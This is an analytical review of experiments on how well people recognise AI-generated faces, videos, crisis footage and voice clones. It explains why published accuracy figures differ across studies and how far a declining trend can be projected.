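When the comparison is limited to face swaps, the gap shrinks to six points using the published 52.6%, or seven and a half using the counts. Participants' d′ was about 0.9 on the face swaps and 0.7 on the DF26 clips. The margin of error on the seven-and-a-half-point gap would be nearly six points if every answer were independent. It is actually larger because each person gave many answers and each method made many clips, so the data are compatible with little or no difference.

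Text-to-video fakes were about as easy to recognise as face swaps. The lower DF26 average comes from the image-to-video clips, which start from the first frame of a real video. Three open models made all the image-to-video clips. For Wan 2.2 and LTX 2.3, the recognition rate was about 20 percentage points lower for image-to-video clips than for text-to-video clips, while for HunyuanVideo 1.5 the two rates hardly differed. Sarfraz and colleagues had found that image-to-video clips were much easier to spot, so a real starting frame does not always make a fake harder to recognise.

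Participants recognised the newer face swaps more often than the older ones. They recognised 46% of the clips from the three methods published in 2020 and 2021 (79 of 170) and 74% of those from the four published in 2022 and 2023 (132 of 178). The eighth method, InSwapper, has no publication date in the list. Newer methods are not always designed to be more realistic, and at least one of these, MobileFaceSwap, sacrifices some quality to run on phones. The source footage also matters. LivePortrait, a reenactment method, appears in two of the datasets, and the same participants recognised 94% of its clips in Celeb-DF++ and 77% in DeepSpeak v2.

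### Crisis footage

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (August 2026) reports how well 20 reviewers recognised fake crisis videos from nine generators. The fakes in its dataset, RA-Bench, are image-to-video clips that continue from the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. On average, reviewers recognised 68.6% of clips from the four open-source generators as fake, and 52.9% from the five closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. The hardest to recognise were clips from Seedance 2.0, made by ByteDance, at 40.7%, and Kling, at 45.1%. Every reviewer did better on the open-source clips, so the difference is not due to a few outliers.

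The reviewers labelled 22.8% of the real videos as generated, so they did better than guessing even on Seedance 2.0 videos, with a d′ of about 0.5. However, 633 of the generated videos, or about 4%, each fooled five reviewers in turn.

In DF26, by contrast, participants recognised 65% of clips from the closed models, compared with 47% of text-to-video clips from the open models. The two studies' results also differed for the same generator, Wan 2.2. RA-Bench reviewers recognised about 67% of the clips from two versions of it, while DF26 participants recognised 33.6% of its image-to-video clips, and the false-alarm rates were almost equal. The RA-Bench clips show crises, while the DF26 clips show one person talking. The RA-Bench reviewers also had far more practice, averaging roughly 2,700 judgments each.

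## Why studies disagree and how far the trend can be extended

Recent experiments have produced figures from 43% to 89%, partly because they measure different things. Sarfraz and colleagues reported accuracy on fakes, separately for each technique. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported an overall accuracy of 89% in *VideoASMR-Bench*, which used ASMR videos, close-up recordings of tapping, brushing or cutting that many viewers find soothing. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) reported an overall accuracy of 78% in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. They had volunteers film everyday actions at home on their phones, then swapped the faces with publicly available tools.

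| Test | People | Fakes in the test | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 text-to-video | 87 | 6 | 43% | Accuracy on fakes |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, LTX image-to-video | 87 | 6 | 79% | Accuracy on fakes |
| Wang and colleagues, seven video generators | 10 | Probably about 70 | 89% | Overall accuracy |
| Postiglione and colleagues, phone footage | 100 | 500 | 78% | Overall accuracy |
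| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, StyleGAN2 faces | 2,203 | Up to 300 | 49% | Overall accuracy |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, face-swap videos | 1,901 | 35 | 63% | Overall accuracy |

Averaging each of the 43% and 79% figures with the 64% accuracy on real clips in the same test gives about 54% and 72%. The figures across the table still span 40 points.

The 89% figure is the least reliable. Only ten people took part, some of them video-generation researchers, and they may have judged very few clips. For four of the generators, Wang and colleagues also give an F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of "fake" answers that were right. All the published human scores exactly match a test with 40 real clips and ten fakes per generator in which people wrongly flagged seven real clips as fake and caught eight fakes from Veo 3.1, nine from the larger Wan 2.2 model and all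 ten from each of the others. If that was the test, the ten-point gap between Sora 2 (91.25%) and Veo 3.1 (81.25%) is a difference of two clips.

Sarfraz and colleagues had more participants but used only six clips per technique. Veo 3 made all the text-to-video clips and LTX Video made all the image-to-video ones, so the 36-point gap between the techniques could come from the technique, the model or the choice of clips. Recruiting more participants would not separate these explanations. In DF26, image-to-video clips from a later LTX model were among the hardest to spot.

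### Which fakes and which real items

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues directly measured the effect of hand-picking images in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). They made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, kept 450 that did not look fake at first glance, and put them on a public website with 149 photographs. Visitors correctly identified 76% of the fakes and 74% of the photographs. The researchers then took 39 of the chosen images, ran each prompt again at least 11 times and tested all the results. The hand-picked images were harder to spot than 408 of the 482 new ones. Hand-picking had lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. The effects for Stable Diffusion and Firefly are as large as the drop that Epoch AI measured between early Midjourney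 and models released since 2025.

Researchers can also select images after the test. Kamali and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any image that more than 90% of people classified correctly, which removed 68 fakes and four real photographs. With those fakes included, accuracy on fakes would be about 79%.

The comparison between faces and videos by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues is hard to interpret because they removed StyleGAN2 faces with visible flaws but chose face-swap videos for things like framing, lighting and sound quality. The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* suggests that people did better on video because they noticed inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing. That may be right, but the videos also came from a different kind of generator, and different students rated them on a different scale. Participants in the experiment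 by Rössler and colleagues reached 72% accuracy without seeing any movement, on still frames from manipulated videos. Showing people single frames from the Florida videos would be a simple way to test how much motion matters.

The real items matter just as much. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy on individual real photographs ranged from 28% to 92%, so a researcher could get a high or low false-alarm rate just by choosing different photographs. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people recognised real nature footage only 48% of the time, compared with an average of about 72% for real film and historical clips. Their published percentages and odds ratios imply that people flagged Veo 3's nature clips as fake about 36% of the time, less often than they flagged real nature footage (52%). For film scenes, people flagged Veo 3's clips 55% of the time and real ones about 29% of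 the time. These figures are fragile because there were only two Veo 3 clips per theme, but they show how detection of one model's clips can be above or below chance within a single experiment.

Convincing fakes can make real items seem less real. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners judged real voices less real when they heard them among good voice clones than among more artificial computer voices.

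### Subject matter and the form of the test

Kamali and colleagues found that people caught 73% of fake portraits and 77% of fake full-body pictures, a gap they attribute to the simpler poses and blurred backgrounds of portraits. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), however, reports that people were better at spotting AI portraits than other AI images. Kamali and colleagues had put extra work into their Stable Diffusion portraits, combining models and regenerating flawed faces and hands, so the difference may be due as much to that work as to the type of picture. The size of the face in the frame had a larger effect in one of the tests by Postiglione and colleagues, which used manipulated YouTube videos. Accuracy rose from about 67% for small faces to 87% for large ones.

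Showing items in pairs raises scores without making anyone more perceptive. If a viewer has no bias, signal detection theory gives

share correct, single items = Φ(d′/2)

share correct, pairs = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 1 gives 69% on single items and 76% on pairs. The experiment in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* used both formats, so its results can test the formula. From the single-image scores, the formula predicts 60%, 71%, 80%, 96% and 86% on pairs for the five generators, in the order of the earlier table. The measured scores were 62%, 67%, 79%, 95% and 85%. The format therefore accounts for nearly all of the advantage of pairs.

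There is less evidence on the effect of sound. Wang and colleagues let people hear the clips but compared sound with silence only for AI models, whose accuracy on Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 clips rose by about five points with sound. Sora 2 often added speech where viewers would expect tapping or cutting noises, a mistake that people would probably notice too. A well-cloned voice gives listeners far fewer clues. The 172 participants in the study by Ivory and colleagues were right about 65% of faces but only 54% of voices. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues played videos with sound to 897 students and without it to another 1,004. Comparing the two groups would be a good way to measure the effect of sound, but their 63% figure combines them.

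An "uncertain" option usually has a small effect on measured accuracy, and the size of the effect depends on the scoring. In the crisis-video test, about 5% of answers on real videos were "Uncertain", and all of them counted as wrong. Counting half of them as right would raise accuracy on real videos from 71.9% to about 74.5%. Postiglione and colleagues used a five-point scale whose middle answer converts to exactly 0.5, the cut-off between "real" and "fake", so whether an undecided viewer's answer counts as correct depends on the rule for ties.

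### Who takes part

Age can matter more than any of these format choices. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Among those using phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 points per year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among those using computers, it fell by about nine points over the same age range. The students in the Florida experiments were around 20 on average, and Ivory and colleagues recruited nobody over 30, so neither sample provides much evidence about older people.

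Unusual ability also affects detection rates. Gray and colleagues found that untrained "super-recognizers", people with exceptional memory for faces, detected 41% of StyleGAN3 faces, about ten percentage points more than ordinary participants.

Participants in the Kim and Kim experiment scored 85.2% on average, which is probably strong evidence that people can spot recent AI portraits. But the margin over guessing is smaller than it looks, because two thirds of the images in the pool were AI-generated. If each participant's 20 images followed the same proportions, answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%.

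### From past results to a forecast

Plotting accuracy against publication year often misdates the technology. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues published in January 2026, but their faces came from StyleGAN2, released in 2020, and their videos from a dataset of the same year. Kim and Kim also published in 2026, but used images made in July 2025. Their participants scored 36 points higher than Pehlivanoglu's Florida students did on faces, even though the generators were five years newer. Plotting accuracy against the generator's release date only partly solves the problem, because output from newer models is not always harder to spot, as the two Wan models in DF26 showed.

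The mix of media that studies test has also changed. Suppose people always score 65% on face-swap videos and 50% on StyleGAN faces. If three of four studies use videos one year and three of four use faces two years later, average accuracy falls from 61% to 54%, even though people detect each type as well as before. Meta-analysts can adjust for the type of fake, but type and date overlap so heavily that there are few studies of the same type from different years to compare.

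Even a clean downward trend could not continue in a straight line. Epoch AI's figures fell from 71% to 54%. If they are accuracies on fakes, two more drops of the same size would take them to 20%, and people would call AI images fake less often than they called real photographs fake in most of the experiments described here. A decline in d′ towards zero is more plausible. If d′ started at 2 and halved with each generation of models, unbiased viewers would score 84%, 69%, 60% and 55% on a balanced test. Each drop is smaller than the last, so a straight line through the first two scores would underestimate the next two, predicting 54% and 39%.

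There is still good reason to expect accuracy to fall. Developers train these models to imitate real pictures and footage. With StyleGAN2, they brought many groups of viewers to about chance on one narrow subject, and no known obstacle prevents the same for other subjects. This supports a forecast that accuracy will fall for a given kind of fake made with a given amount of care. Neither this argument nor a pooled average across voices, portraits and crisis videos can show when that will happen.

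### How accuracy falls below chance

People who guess will not score far below 50% over many items, so those who do must perceive a difference between real and fake but mistake which is which. This happens in AI hyperrealism, when people judge AI faces to be human more often than they do real faces. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cites several studies that found this effect.

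Gray and colleagues describe a likely reason why people mistake GAN faces for real ones. GANs tend to produce faces close to the average, with fewer unusual features than real faces have, and viewers take a typical, familiar-looking face for a human one. The study's untrained ordinary participants were right only about 43% of the time overall, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Such results don't imply that accuracy will keep falling. Making faces too average is itself a generator error, and a model that reproduced the full variety of real faces would bring d′ back up to zero. The effect is also absent for some newer faces. In a study by Ivory and colleagues, participants called 74% of real faces real but only 43% of faces from Firefly, a diffusion model.

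### Whether people adapt

Forecasts based only on better generators also leave out changes in viewers. Kim and Kim argue that people learn as they see more AI images, and found that participants who reported more exposure were more accurate. The correlation was modest (0.25 on phones and 0.13 on computers), and it could arise because people who are good at spotting AI images notice more of them and so report more exposure.

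The strongest evidence that people can improve comes from a training study by Dawel and colleagues. They taught 45 people to attend to their overall impressions of a face, and all of them improved on faces they had not seen before. Average accuracy nearly doubled. According to ANU, the training covered six qualities, including distinctiveness, symmetry and attractiveness. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical and attractive than real ones, but untrained people often take these qualities as signs of a real person. Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts around 50% or lower. If it started below 50%, as it did for the untrained ordinary participants in the study by Gray and colleagues, the training may have worked largely by teaching people to reverse a judgment they were already making, which would be easier to learn than a new perceptual skill.

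But a cue that works on one generator may fail on the next. Dawel and colleagues used StyleGAN faces and do not yet know whether the training works on faces from other generators. Results from Ivory and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. Their participants rated Firefly faces slightly more distinctive than real ones (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale), whereas GAN faces tend to look less distinctive than real ones. Someone who had learned to suspect bland faces would therefore tend to suspect the real faces more than the Firefly ones. The difference is small, though, and other cues may still work on newer generators. In the same experiment, people who said they relied more on smooth skin were more accurate.

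Researchers have tested people on StyleGAN2 faces for years, which provides a rough check on whether people learn to spot fakes without training. Overall accuracy in these tests has ranged from 44% to 60% since 2021, with no clear sign of learning. However, few people knowingly see StyleGAN2 faces, and familiarity with ChatGPT's style may have grown much faster. To separate viewers' learning from changes in the generators, researchers would need to show new viewers the same old fakes every year, alongside a random sample of fakes from the latest models.

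### From the test to everyday viewing

Nearly all these experiments tell people to look for fakes. Ivory and colleagues warn that detection may be substantially worse when nothing has raised a viewer's suspicion. The instruction can have a strong effect. Visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website began by calling 63% of images fake, though the tendency faded after a few images. People also look longer in a test than they might while scrolling. When the researchers limited viewing to one second, accuracy on fakes was 72%, compared with 82% at 20 seconds.

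Fakes are probably also much rarer in most people's feeds than in a balanced test. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 images are fake, and a viewer does as well as the visitors to that website, catching 76% of fakes and wrongly flagging 26% of photographs. The viewer would flag about 15 fakes and 255 real images, so roughly 94% of the flagged images would be real. Most people would become less suspicious as a result and miss more fakes. But everyday viewers can check who posted a picture and whether anyone else has reported the event, which most experiments prevent.

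Hand-picked fakes cause the opposite error, understating how often people detect ordinary AI images, because those include many that a researcher would have thrown out. How much this matters depends on who makes the fake. Someone who posts hundreds of images a day cannot inspect each one closely, so the unselected images that Kamali and colleagues tested are the better guide to how many people will notice. But a person forging a single photograph of a politician can generate 50 versions and publish the best, so the results for hand-picked images are more relevant.
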